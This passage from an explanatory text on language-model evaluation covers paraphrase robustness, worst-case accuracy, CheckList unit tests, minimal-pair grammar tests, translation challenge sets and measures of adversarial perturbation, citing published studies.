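The two small models look very stable because they almost always declined to answer. On a subset of the questions, Llama did not attempt 95% and Qwen did not attempt 97%. Stability scores also depend on how the evaluator groups answers. Here, a model that gave a different wrong name for every wording would count as perfectly stable, because all its answers would be grouped as "incorrect".

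Results on CondaQA, a dataset about negation, show the difference between the two kinds of consistency in a single model. Each question comes with one edited passage that paraphrases the negation and another that removes it, which may change the answer. Johnson and Marasović report that one version of UnifiedQA had almost the same accuracy on both kinds of pair, 66.3% with the paraphrases and 67.1% with the negation removed. It got both answers right in 58.2% of the paraphrase pairs but only 42.4% of the negation-removal pairs. Relative consistency was 100 for the first kind and 10 for the second. These results would be expected if the model often kept its answer whether or not the edit changed the correct one.

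### Mean, spread and worst case over wordings

When an evaluator has several wordings of each question, there are several ways to summarise the results. Take an invented test with four questions and three wordings of each:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | right | right | right |
| Question 2 | right | wrong | right |
| Question 3 | wrong | right | right |
| Question 4 | right | right | wrong |
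| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Mean accuracy is 75%. Worst-case accuracy, the share of questions that the model gets right in every wording, is 25%. Best-case accuracy, the share it gets right in at least one wording, is 100%.

Spread can be measured between the accuracies of the wordings or within each question. The three wordings have identical accuracies, so the standard deviation between them is 0. *RoParQ* (2025) takes the standard deviation over three paraphrases of each question and averages it over questions, which here gives about 0.35. This measure detects the instability, but it is the same for two right answers out of three as for one, and it is 0 for a model that is always wrong, so it is informative only alongside the mean.

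The pattern in the invented test is common in practice. Faghih and colleagues found that mean accuracy over paraphrases was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording and never more than 7.3 points away. Results on individual questions were much less stable. Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, both on the original wording and when they scored each question by the model's most frequent outcome across wordings. The two outcomes differed on 23.1% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

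In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) measured worst and best cases with more drastic rewordings. They tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with an average of about 20 rewordings per problem. Some rewordings changed only the spacing or politeness, while others turned the problem into a story about a chef or into something like a computer program. Like Faghih and colleagues, they ran the models without random sampling so that variation between repeated runs of the same input would not affect the results.

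| Model and benchmark | Right in every wording | Right in the original wording | Right in at least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Phi-4, GSM8K | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 2.8% | 48.4% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MATH-Hard | 16.2% | 61.8% | 93.6% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-Hard | 0.0% | 9.0% | 46.6% |

The gap between worst and best case averaged 74.7 points across all models and benchmarks. Thakur and colleagues also found that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, while weak models often gain more than they lose. Much of this difference arises because scores cannot exceed 100%, so a model that starts at 94.8% can gain at most 5.2 points but could lose up to 94.8.

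Faghih and colleagues treat best-case accuracy as an approximate upper bound on what a model knows, but each added wording gives the model another chance to guess correctly. A model that guessed at random among four options, separately for each of 20 wordings, would almost certainly be right at least once.

### Changing the wording of the whole test

Some benchmarks use one prompt for all questions, and the evaluator rewords that prompt. The worst case is then the lowest average score that any wording of the prompt produces. It can't be lower than the worst-case accuracy above, which allows a different worst wording for each question. In the invented test, it is 75%, while the worst-case accuracy is 25%.

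Rewording a prompt can change which model appears better. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of how structurally novel models' outputs are, tried six wordings of one prompt. The rank correlation between the models' scores for each pair of wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 points with one wording and 7.97 with another. Since each model gave only ten responses to each new wording, some of this variation is probably due to chance.

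Rewording sometimes matters less. According to Faghih and colleagues, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a large study with five paraphrases of each question, found that scores fell but the rankings largely held. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no statistically reliable change in how often four models made a particular kind of choice after 262 prompts were paraphrased. That study compared averages, so individual answers may still have changed. It also kept a paraphrase only if two separate models accepted it on every criterion, which may have removed some of the stranger rewordings.

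### When the worst case is the right summary

Worst-case accuracy is also suitable when there is no attacker but the model has to handle every reasonable wording of an input. If two patients ask the same question about a drug in different words, a right answer to one doesn't make up for a wrong answer to the other. Faghih and colleagues argue that many high-stakes uses need this kind of invariance.

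The mean, preferably weighted by how common each wording is, is the better measure of how often typical users will get a right answer. Worst-case scoring counts a failure on a rare wording, such as an arithmetic problem phrased as a computer program, as much as a failure on an ordinary paraphrase. If an application always uses the same prompt template, other templates don't affect its performance, though the users' own wording will still vary.

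Avoiding risky kinds of rewording may not be enough, because it can still be hard to predict which particular prompt will fail. Thakur and colleagues did find that largely the same kinds of rewording did the most damage in all eight of their models. The models lost 48.9% of their right answers when a problem was broken into a series of smaller questions, and 11.7% when the spacing was changed. But *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites research on the RobustAlpacaEval benchmark in which even high-performing models did substantially worse on their worst prompts, which were often unpredictable.

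Worst-case accuracy also depends on the number of wordings, because adding one can lower it but never raise it. If a model has a 98% chance of getting any wording right, independently of the others, its worst-case accuracy is 98% with one wording, 90% with five, 82% with ten and 67% with twenty, while its mean accuracy stays at 98%. Real errors are not independent, so worst-case accuracy usually falls more slowly, but a score over five wordings is still not comparable with one over twenty. In the tests by Thakur and colleagues, the number of rewordings per problem ranged from 3 to 92.

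Thakur and colleagues also measured how many problems had at least one rewording that changed the model's answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With all the rewordings in this analysis, about 13 per problem, 67.2% of problems did. A single random rewording revealed 30% of those problems, five revealed 74% and ten revealed 93%. They conclude that an evaluator can save money by using fewer rewordings. But the figure has to reach 100% once all 13 are included, so the levelling-off doesn't show that 50 rewordings would reveal few more such problems.

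Invalid rewordings distort worst-case scores more than mean scores. If 2% of rewordings change the correct answer, a perfect model tested on twenty rewordings per question would appear to fail about a third of the questions, while its mean score would fall by only 2 points. Faghih and colleagues had people check about 1,250 paraphrase pairs, and 92% to 98% passed, depending on the dataset. Thakur and colleagues used language models to write and check the rewordings and to judge the answers, with no human check. When they used different models for these roles, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to between 34.0% and 36.2%, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

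In one of the paper's own examples, Phi-4 may have been marked wrong for a correct answer. A rewording had turned a problem about the thickness of four books into a series of questions, and Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information. The published rewording is abridged, so a reader can't tell whether the full version still included all the measurements.

An evaluator who reports a worst case should therefore give the number of wordings, use the same wordings for every model and have people read the rewordings that caused failures. A less extreme alternative is the share of questions that a model gets right in at least 90% of wordings. With ten or more wordings, one bad rewording can't by itself make a model fail a question, and the score doesn't keep falling towards zero as the evaluator adds wordings.

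## Pass-or-fail tests of single abilities

Groups of related inputs may still require several abilities at once. Another approach is to test one ability at a time, with items so simple that a competent model should get nearly all of them right. Software engineers do something similar with unit tests, which are short checks of a single function. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which adapts the idea for language systems.

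### The CheckList grid

An evaluator who uses CheckList fills in a grid. The rows are abilities, and the paper suggests ten to start with: vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms and antonyms), robustness to typos, named entities, fairness, order in time, negation, coreference (who "he" or "she" is), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. The columns are three types of test:

| Test type | What the evaluator expects | Example for a sentiment classifier |
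|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | The right label on a simple item | "The food is not poor" is positive or neutral |
| Invariance | The same answer after an edit that doesn't affect the label | "Canada" replaces "Cuba" in a tweet to an airline |
| Directional expectation | A change in a known direction, or at least none in the wrong direction | Adding "You are lame" doesn't make a tweet more positive |

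The measure for every cell is the failure rate, the share of test cases in which the model does not behave as expected. Only minimum functionality tests need gold labels. The other two types can compare a model's outputs before and after an edit, so they also work on unlabelled text such as real tweets.

In CheckList's invariance tests, a model fails only if its answer changes and its probability shifts by more than 0.1. If the probability of "positive" drops from 0.52 to 0.48, the label changes but the model passes. CheckList's failure rate can therefore be lower than the share of changed answers, which is one minus the invariance rate. In the directional tests for sentiment, a model fails if adding a compliment lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.80, even though the label stays the same.

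Most test cases come from templates. The template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces 200 sentences from four negations, five verbs and ten things. The tool uses the language model RoBERTa to suggest words for the gaps, and the user sorts them into positive, negative and neutral lists.

### Failures in commercial systems

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran their tests on the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa after fine-tuning both on film reviews. These are some of the failure rates, in percent:

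| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral statement ("The company is Australian") | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| Negative phrase added to a tweet | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Location swapped | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Changed opinion ("I used to hate this airline, although now I like it") | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Negated negative ("The food is not poor") | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
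| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't") | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

The paper presents tests with high failure rates, so these figures don't describe the services' average quality. But the test sentences are simple, and customers were already using the services.

An ordinary test set can miss a model's weaknesses. BERT was 91.5% accurate on film-review sentences that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of the tests with the negation at the end. Real reviews probably contain other clues to the writer's opinion, which the template removes.

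Two user studies examined whether CheckList helps people find such problems. Microsoft's sentiment team already had its own tests for negation and emojis, plus years of customer complaints. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs it hadn't known about. The other study gave 18 people two hours to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. They worked in three equal groups, with these average results:

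| | No guidance | List of abilities | List and template tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Abilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came from the list of abilities, and the templates added relatively little. With only six people per group, the small difference between the last two columns could be chance. The participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, but a new user who rated them again reached nearly the same totals.

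### Accurate models that fail simple tests

Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned their 19 models to recognise duplicate questions, then ran 53 CheckList tests on them. All the models were more than 89% accurate on the ordinary test set. Their accuracy on the CheckList items was much lower and more varied, and the smallest OPT model got only 51%.

Results on individual tests were also uneven. The models exceeded 95% accuracy on fewer than 45% of the tests and scored below 60% on 15% to 35% of them. On seven tests covering five abilities, no model scored above 60%.

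Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off, and on several tests accuracy fell by 10% from one size to the next. The 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Tülu-2 were no better than the 11-billion-parameter T5.

### Preference tests

A language model can also reveal what it has learned about grammar without answering a question. It assigns a probability to any string of text, so an evaluator can give it a correct sentence and a minimally different wrong one, and check which it finds more probable. For the pair "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", the model passes if the first gets the higher probability. The measure is the share of pairs that it passes:

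$$\text{preference accuracy}=\frac{\#\{\text{pairs}:\ \log P(s^{+})>\log P(s^{-})\}}{\#\{\text{pairs}\}},\qquad \log P(s)=\sum_{t}\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

Here *s*⁺ is the correct sentence, *s*⁻ is the wrong one, and each *w* is a token (a word or part of a word). Random guessing scores 50%.

For translation, both probabilities also depend on the source sentence. *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?* (Sennrich, 2016) introduced LingEval97, a set of about 97,000 pairs. Each pair has a human translation from English into German and a copy in which a program has introduced one error, such as a verb that disagrees with its subject, a missing "nicht" ("not") or two swapped letters in a name.

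Sennrich compared three systems whose BLEU scores on the 2016 test set were within 0.7 points of one another and found two differences that BLEU had not shown. One system produced its output in word pieces and the other two character by character. When more than 15 words separated a verb from its subject, the word-piece system preferred the right verb 90.7% of the time, against 85.2% and 82.3% for the character systems. Both character systems did better on unfamiliar names, scoring over 98% against 96.1% for the word-piece system.

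*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to English grammar. It contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, generated from templates and a vocabulary of over 3,000 words and grouped into 12 phenomena. GPT-2 chose the correct sentence in 81.5% of pairs, compared with 88.6% for individual people. GPT-2 did best on reflexives ("Many girls insulted themselves", not "herself"), at 99.6%, and worst on limits to how questions can rearrange a sentence ("Which bikes is John fixing?", not "Which is John fixing bikes?"), at 70.6%.

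The scoring rule can affect the result when the two sentences have different numbers of tokens. Suppose the correct sentence has a log-probability of −20 over eight tokens and the wrong one −21 over nine. The correct sentence scores higher by total log-probability, but the wrong one scores higher by average log-probability per token (−2.33 against −2.50). Warstadt and colleagues use the total for the whole sentence, while *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark that includes *BLiMP*, uses the average per token. Warstadt and colleagues tried several measures and found no drastic differences, but a report should still name the rule it uses.

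### Why the sentences come in pairs

Critics have objected that people can judge a sentence without seeing a second one. If probability reflected grammar, they argue, some cut-off should separate the good sentences from the bad. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, reply that a sentence's probability also depends on how likely anyone is to express its message *m*:

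$$P(s)=\sum_{m}\sum_{g\in\{0,1\}}P(s\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m),$$

where *g* is 1 if the speaker follows the grammar and 0 if not. When two sentences carry nearly the same message, *P*(*m*) largely cancels out and the remaining difference is mostly grammar. When they don't, the message can outweigh the grammar. GPT-2 finds "The moon emerge" more probable than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

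The results fit this account. Two models gave the higher score to the correct sentence in about 80% of pairs. When the sentences were pooled, a random grammatical sentence scored above a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after adjustments for length and word frequency.

A badly matched pair is therefore a bad test. A model may assign a higher probability to "He went to the store herself" than to "Cordelia went to the store herself" only because "he" is far more common than "Cordelia". Comparing possible answers to a question brings a related problem, because a model may split its probability among several forms of the correct answer, such as "Paris" and "PARIS" (*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, 2026).

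The alternative is to ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical. Hu and colleagues argue that this underestimates how much grammar the model has learned, because a correct answer also requires it to have learned what "grammatical" means and how to answer questions. A model could have learned the grammar and still fail because it had never seen the word "grammatical".

### Preferences and what a system writes

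Users of a translation system see the translations it produces, not how it scores a pair of given ones. Sennrich acknowledged that a system might score the correct translation in a pair higher and still make the tested error in its own translation, or score the wrong one higher and translate correctly. In a German sentence that began with the object, one of his systems gave a higher score to a plural verb with the singular subject "Robert Lewandowski". The system's own translation put the subject first and used the correct verb form.

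Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, measured how misleading this can be. They tested for two errors that translation systems hardly ever make. One was replacing a random noun with "Ding" ("thing"), and the other was using the genitive after German prepositions that take the dative. For comparison, they included two errors that systems do make. They ran each test with pairs based on human translations and again with pairs based on the output of commercial translation systems. These are the preference accuracies of small models trained to imitate larger ones:

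| Error in the wrong version | Does it occur in real output? | Pairs from human translations | Pairs from machine translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ding" replaces a noun | Very rarely | 94.7% | 98.7% |
| Genitive instead of dative | Very rarely | 91.2% | 99.6% |
| Missing "un-" | Sometimes | 78.3% | 93.9% |
| Missing clause | Sometimes | 71.3% | 86.3% |

Taken at face value, the human-based results suggest that these models sometimes write "Ding" for other nouns, since they preferred it in 5.3% of pairs. Vamvas and Sennrich attribute such false alarms to the human translations, which are often sentences that the model would be unlikely to write. Its ranking of two such sentences is a poor guide to its usual output. The larger models preferred "Ding" in only 0.9% of the human-based pairs.

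They recommend building pairs from machine-generated text when the aim is to predict what a system will write. But with this method they had to drop many items that they couldn't check automatically, which shrank the test for the missing "un-" from 408 pairs to 180. The remaining pairs may be easier. Human-written pairs are still useful for testing how a system handles text it would not have produced itself, for example when a translator types the beginning of a sentence and the system has to continue it.

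### Pass thresholds

A unit test in ordinary software either passes or fails, but a language model may fail 3% of a test's cases. CheckList reports the failure rate, and the user decides what rate is acceptable. The 95% and 60% levels that Gupta and colleagues used are convenient cut-offs for describing results, not standards that a model must meet before release.

A sensible threshold depends on how much harm a failure would do. In CheckList's user study, participants rated the severity of bugs from 1 to 5, where 3 meant worth fixing, 4 meant the model might be unfit for production, and 5 meant no model with the bug should be in production. A team could set a maximum failure rate for each severity level before seeing the results. Otherwise it may be tempted to choose a threshold its model already meets.

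The threshold must also account for what a model could score without the ability. On a preference test, 60% is only slightly better than guessing. In many minimum functionality tests, every case has the same right answer, so a model that always gives that answer never fails. For example, when tested on detecting duplicate questions, RoBERTa never failed to tell "How can I become a biased person?" from "How can I become a person who is not biased?" But it failed 88.6% of the time on pairs such as "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative", which mean the same thing. A model that answered "not duplicate" whenever only one of the questions contained "not" would do about the same. As with contrast sets, evaluators can address this by adding a test with the opposite answer and requiring the model to pass both.

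### Narrow templates

A template holds most of a sentence constant, so a test may cover only a small part of the ability it is named after. RoBERTa had no failures on questions about someone's life before and after "becoming an agent", but it failed 34.4% of the time when the questions were about eating before or after 10pm. A tester who used only the first template would have concluded that the model could tell "before" from "after".

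The words used to fill a template's gaps can also change the failure rate. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a BERT model statements such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. When the man was not the doctor, the model wrongly chose him 89.1% of the time, but when the woman was not the doctor, it wrongly chose her 3.2% of the time. With equal numbers of each case, the overall failure rate would be about 46%, which would look like a general weakness with negation and hide the gender bias.

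*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises *BLiMP* on similar grounds, because its templates often produce sentences with implausible meanings and little variety in structure. Warstadt and colleagues had already argued that an odd sentence such as "Sam ran around some glaciers" is equally odd in both versions, so the comparison is still fair. That answers the objection about meaning but not the one about variety. Pairs from the same template are also not fully independent pieces of evidence.

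A template can repeat one mistake across many examples, so the labels need checking. *BLiMP* had 20 people judge five pairs from each set and kept a set if the majority agreed with the labels on at least four. This check catches badly broken templates but can miss moderately faulty ones. A set in which people would reject 30% of the pairs would still have about a 53% chance of passing.

### What a pass or a failure supports

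The commercial services passed CheckList's fairness tests by labelling sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". *HateCheck* (2020), a suite of pass-or-fail tests for hate-speech detectors, likewise cautions that passing one of its tests reveals the absence of a particular weakness, not necessarily a general strength.

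A pass is even weaker evidence if the training data resembles the test. *Learning from the Worst* (2020) trained a series of hate-speech classifiers on successive rounds of new data. On *HateCheck*, the first classifier was about 60% accurate, while the fourth correctly classified 95% of the hateful items and 93% of the non-hateful ones. But some of the data exploited weaknesses similar to those that *HateCheck* tests, so the paper warns that the suite may not be truly independent.

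*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether a good answer to one well-chosen question is a sign of wider understanding in language models, as teachers often take it to be in people. The seven models tested defined 32 concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but all had a high "potemkin rate", the share of further questions about a concept that a model gets wrong after defining it correctly. A correct definition was therefore poor evidence that a model could use the concept, so it is safer to test the use directly, in several forms.

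A failure can be stronger evidence than a pass. If the items are easy, valid and in a format the model knows, a high failure rate shows that the model is unreliable on inputs of that kind, though not that it lacks the ability altogether. For example, BERT had a 94.6% failure rate on neutral statements. Its training data contained only positive and negative labels, so Ribeiro and colleagues counted a probability of "positive" between one third and two thirds as "neutral". The failures may be due more to that arrangement than to a poor grasp of the sentences.

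Reported failures also go out of date. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) warns against presenting the failures of older or weaker models as limits of current ones. He found papers that cited Jia and Liang's 2017 results as if they applied to the systems of 2020, although newer models already did much better on the same test by 2019. Of ten papers he looked at from the analysis track of a 2021 conference, none studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. On one commonsense test, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a later model, DeBERTa, scored 96%.

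Bowman thinks such understatement does damage. The operator of a harmful but useful system can see that it works, so has little reason to trust researchers who claim it doesn't understand language, even when they are right about the harm. Understatement also makes it harder to prepare for more capable systems. He considers exaggerated claims of success no safer. By his argument, CheckList's 2019 failure rates should always appear with their date and should not be used to describe the services the same companies sell now.

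### Tests written by language models

Writing templates by hand is slow. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AutoTestForge*, estimate that a person needs about an hour to write five to seven templates covering one or two abilities. Their program instead has language models write the templates, rate their fluency and return only those scoring at least 9.5 out of 10. CheckList's software fills in the gaps, another model varies the wording, and several models vote on whether the labels are right. The resulting tests detected errors in 30.89% of cases for sentiment and 34.58% for sentence similarity, more than existing datasets and tools.

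A higher error rate doesn't necessarily mean better tests, since wrong labels raise it too. Checking labels by a vote among models helps only if the models don't share the same weakness. On the 2019 sentences with negation at the end, the Microsoft and Amazon services were wrong every time, so a majority vote among the three commercial services would have rejected every correct label. The vote is least reliable where all the models perform poorly, which is where a new test would be most useful.

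In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) use one model as a "scientist" that chooses which abilities to test, proposes tasks for another model or itself, and judges the answers. The method produced thousands of findings about what models could and couldn't do, and the automatic scores agreed well with human surveys. This could make tests less narrow than hand-written ones, since people tend to test the abilities they have already thought of. But when a model tests itself, the same misunderstanding may affect its questions, answers and marking.

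*Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) therefore treats a model's judgement as only one source of evidence. For high-stakes uses, it also calls for fixed rules, reference answers, human decisions, adversarial inputs and repeated runs. For model-written tests, people can focus on cases where the voting models disagree and a sample of the apparent failures. They should also read some cases where all the models agree, because a shared mistake would not show up as a disagreement.

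## Measuring failures in generated text

Translation systems, summarisers and chat models write free text, which can be correct in many forms. A classifier has made a mistake if a typo in a review switches its label from "positive" to "negative", but a translation is no worse if the same typo makes the system write "large" instead of "big". Mille and colleagues point out that when an altered input changes a generated text, it is unclear whether the change was desirable or improved the text.

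Reusing the task metric doesn't settle the question if that metric counts shared words. Take the French sentence "Je crains que Max ne vienne nous voir", from *A Challenge Set for French → English Machine Translation* (Isabelle and Kuhn, 2018). The word "ne" usually belongs to a negation, but here it has no negative meaning. The reference translation is "I'm afraid Max is coming to see us". These are the BLEU scores of two invented translations, ignoring punctuation and counting "I'm" and "isn't" as one word each:

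| Translation | Is it right? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| I fear Max is coming to visit us | Yes | 0.37 |
| I'm afraid Max isn't coming to see us | No, it means the opposite | 0.50 |

The wrong translation scores higher because it differs from the reference in only one word. A wrong pronoun can lower the score even less. If the reference is "I borrowed a book from them" and a system outputs "from him", BLEU is 0.76. In a 24-word sentence where only the last word is wrong, BLEU is 0.96.

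### Asking people about one difficulty at a time

Isabelle and colleagues avoided the problem by asking human judges yes-or-no questions. For each question, three bilingual native speakers of French saw the English sentence, a reference translation with the relevant words highlighted, and the outputs of four unnamed systems in random order. The judges had to abstain if a system had reworded the sentence so that the difficulty no longer arose. All three agreed on 89% of the outputs.

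The sentences tested three kinds of difference between English and French. Translating some of them required grammatical information that English words don't show, such as which verb ending to use. Others contained a word whose French equivalent requires a different sentence structure, and the rest used constructions that French lacks or forms differently.

| | Phrase-based 1 | Phrase-based 2 | Neural | Google (neural) |
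|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms | 16% | 16% | 72% | 65% |
| Structure required by a word | 42% | 46% | 52% | 62% |
| Constructions | 33% | 33% | 40% | 75% |
| All sentences | 31% | 32% | 53% | 68% |
| BLEU on ordinary text | 34.2 | 36.5 | 36.9 | not measured |

The second phrase-based system is the first one plus a language model trained on additional French text. The added model raised BLEU much more than the challenge-set score. More French text presumably helps a system choose common phrases, which are likely to match the reference, but doesn't teach it how English constructions correspond to French ones. The in-house neural system, by contrast, had a small gain in BLEU and a large one on the challenge set.

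Isabelle and colleagues conclude that BLEU correlates poorly with performance on their challenge set, but they had BLEU scores for only three systems. They also chose the sentences based partly on what they knew phrase-based systems did badly, which favoured the neural systems. The in-house neural system's 21-point lead over the second phrase-based system is therefore good evidence of progress on those weaknesses, but does not measure how much better the translations were overall.

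The detailed results also show where the newer systems had not improved. The first phrase-based system translated three of the six common idioms correctly, and the in-house neural system translated none. These results leave out the second phrase-based system, but the other three all failed on sentences like "John misses Mary", which in French is "Mary manque à John". The word-for-word version, "John manque à Mary", contains the same four words as the correct translation but means that Mary misses John. Most of these groups have only three to six sentences, so a score of 0% or 100% is weak evidence of how well a system handles the construction in general.

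This method needs new human judgements for every system. For their French–English set of 506 sentences, Isabelle and Kuhn tested Google Translate and DeepL on two dates three months apart, which required 2,024 judgements. One author answered all the questions, the other checked the answers, and they discussed their disagreements. They published the judgements so that others could check them.

Targeted tests are still in use. In its call for new test suites, WMT (2025) explains that general evaluations sometimes fail to distinguish machine translations from human ones, and that seriously misleading errors can get "hidden in the average".

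### When an attack on a translation system succeeds

Translation systems don't output class labels, so an attack on one can't be measured by whether it changes the label. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) propose in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that a successful attack should preserve the meaning of the source sentence but destroy the meaning of the translation. If the attack changes the meaning of the source, a good system should translate it differently.

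Let *x* be the source sentence and *x̂* the altered version, *y* the reference translation, and *y*ₘ and *ŷ*ₘ the system's translations before and after the alteration. With a similarity score *s* between 0 and 1, the two quantities are

$$d=\max\left(0,\ \frac{s(y,y_M)-s(y,\hat y_M)}{s(y,y_M)}\right),\qquad S=s(x,\hat x)+d .$$

Here *d* is the relative drop in the translation's score, with any improvement counted as zero. The attack succeeds if *S* is greater than 1, which means the translation has lost more than the source has. Suppose a translation's similarity to the reference falls from 0.60 to 0.30, so *d* is 0.5. If the similarity between the two source sentences is 0.85, *S* is 1.35 and the attack succeeds. If it is 0.40, *S* is 0.90 and the attack fails, although the translation's score fell by the same amount.

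Michel and colleagues use the relative drop in score so that results are comparable between languages, because some are easier to translate and start from higher scores.

They tested attacks that replace up to three words in a sentence. An unrestricted attack could use any replacement. A second attack could choose only from the ten words that the model represented as most similar to the original, and a third could only swap letters within a word or, if that didn't work, repeat its last letter. These are the average results for one French–English system:

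| Attack | Source similarity | Relative drop | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| Similar words | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| Swapped letters | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

The unrestricted attack damaged the translations most, but it also changed the source sentences most. Swapping letters was the only attack that consistently had an average *S* above 1 across the systems and languages tested.

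### Choosing the similarity score

The scores in that table use chrF, which compares short sequences of characters instead of words. A misspelled or inflected word can therefore still get partial credit. To choose a metric, Michel and colleagues had people rate 900 pairs of French source sentences and 1,200 pairs of English translations from 0 (completely different meaning) to 5 (the same meaning, and both well formed). They then calculated how well three metrics correlated with the ratings, where 1 would be a perfect correlation:

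| | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French sources | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

METEOR matches words, including different forms of the same word and, in some languages, synonyms. chrF had the highest correlation in both languages, though its lead over METEOR was statistically significant only in French. Michel and colleagues suggest that METEOR did relatively well in English because it has a list of English synonyms, and that chrF benefited in French from the many spelling changes. The highest correlation, 0.586, accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings.

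One of their own examples of a failed attack shows how chrF can give a misleading score. The attack changed "C'était en Juillet 1969" to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", which a French reader can easily understand. The system translated the original as "This was in July 1969" but the altered version as "This is. in 1969." The second translation omits the month and is ungrammatical, so a person would probably call the attack a success. But the source similarity was only 0.54, because two typos are a large change to such a short sentence. The relative drop was 0, because the reference was "This is from July, 1969" and the broken translation got credit for starting with "This is". The resulting *S* is 0.54.

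Michel and colleagues recommend reporting the source similarity and the relative drop separately, and adding *S* only if a single number is needed. The threshold of 1 for *S* assumes that a given loss of similarity means the same thing in the source and in the translation, which may not be true when similarity is measured with chrF.

### Describing the output with several measures

The GEM evaluation suites extend these tests to other kinds of generated text. GEM is a benchmark that includes summarising news, simplifying sentences, writing dialogue responses and turning data into text. Mille and colleagues built 80 challenge sets for it. Of these, 31 are subsets of existing test data, 24 contain altered inputs, and the other 25 are samples of the training and validation data and newly collected news articles about Covid-19.

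The alterations include typos, missing final punctuation, reordered input facts, and translation into German and back. Each altered set has about 500 inputs. Mille and colleagues compare the results with those for the same inputs before the change, so a lower score can't come from a harder sample.

They also describe the outputs with three groups of measures. The first counts words shared with a reference. The second estimates similarity in meaning with a neural metric, BERTScore or BLEURT. The third covers variety and length, including vocabulary size and the share of the reference's distinctive words that the model produced.

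Quality scores fell when Mille and colleagues shuffled the facts in the input, even though their order shouldn't matter. Other measures showed that the models used a larger vocabulary but fewer of the distinctive words, so Mille and colleagues think the models may have scored lower because they were ignoring the input and relying more on what they had learned about language in general.

Different measures can also point in opposite directions. These are the scores of one model on WebNLG, a task of describing a list of facts in English:

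| Facts in the input | BLEU | BLEURT | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.34 | 0.20 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 40.05 | 0.03 | 25.0 |
| 5 | 41.18 | −0.10 | 36.2 |
| 7 | 43.24 | −0.14 | 46.2 |

As the input grows from three to seven facts, BLEU rises by 3 points while BLEURT keeps falling. An evaluator might conclude from BLEU alone that the model copes with long inputs, or from BLEURT alone that it gets steadily worse. The table isn't enough to tell which conclusion is right, so someone would have to read the generated texts.

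More measures make the results harder to interpret. With 56 measures on 940 sets and subsets, Mille and colleagues had 52,640 scores per model, and they acknowledge that there are no established best practices for such an evaluation. The scales also differ, so a change of 0.05 could be large for BERTScore, which mostly stayed between 0.9 and 1.0, but trivial for BLEURT, which varied widely between datasets. BLEURT also tended to disagree with the other metrics on altered inputs, perhaps because its training had included similar alterations. Mille and colleagues do not consider their suites a replacement for studies with people.

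### Adversarial tests of the metrics

Metrics like BLEURT are called learned metrics when their developers have trained them to predict human ratings. They can recognise a correct paraphrase that shares few words with the reference, but they can also miss serious errors. Chen and Eger (2022), in *MENLI*, tested for this with a method similar to the preference tests of language models. Each item has a reference, a correct paraphrase, and a near-copy of the reference with an error. For example:

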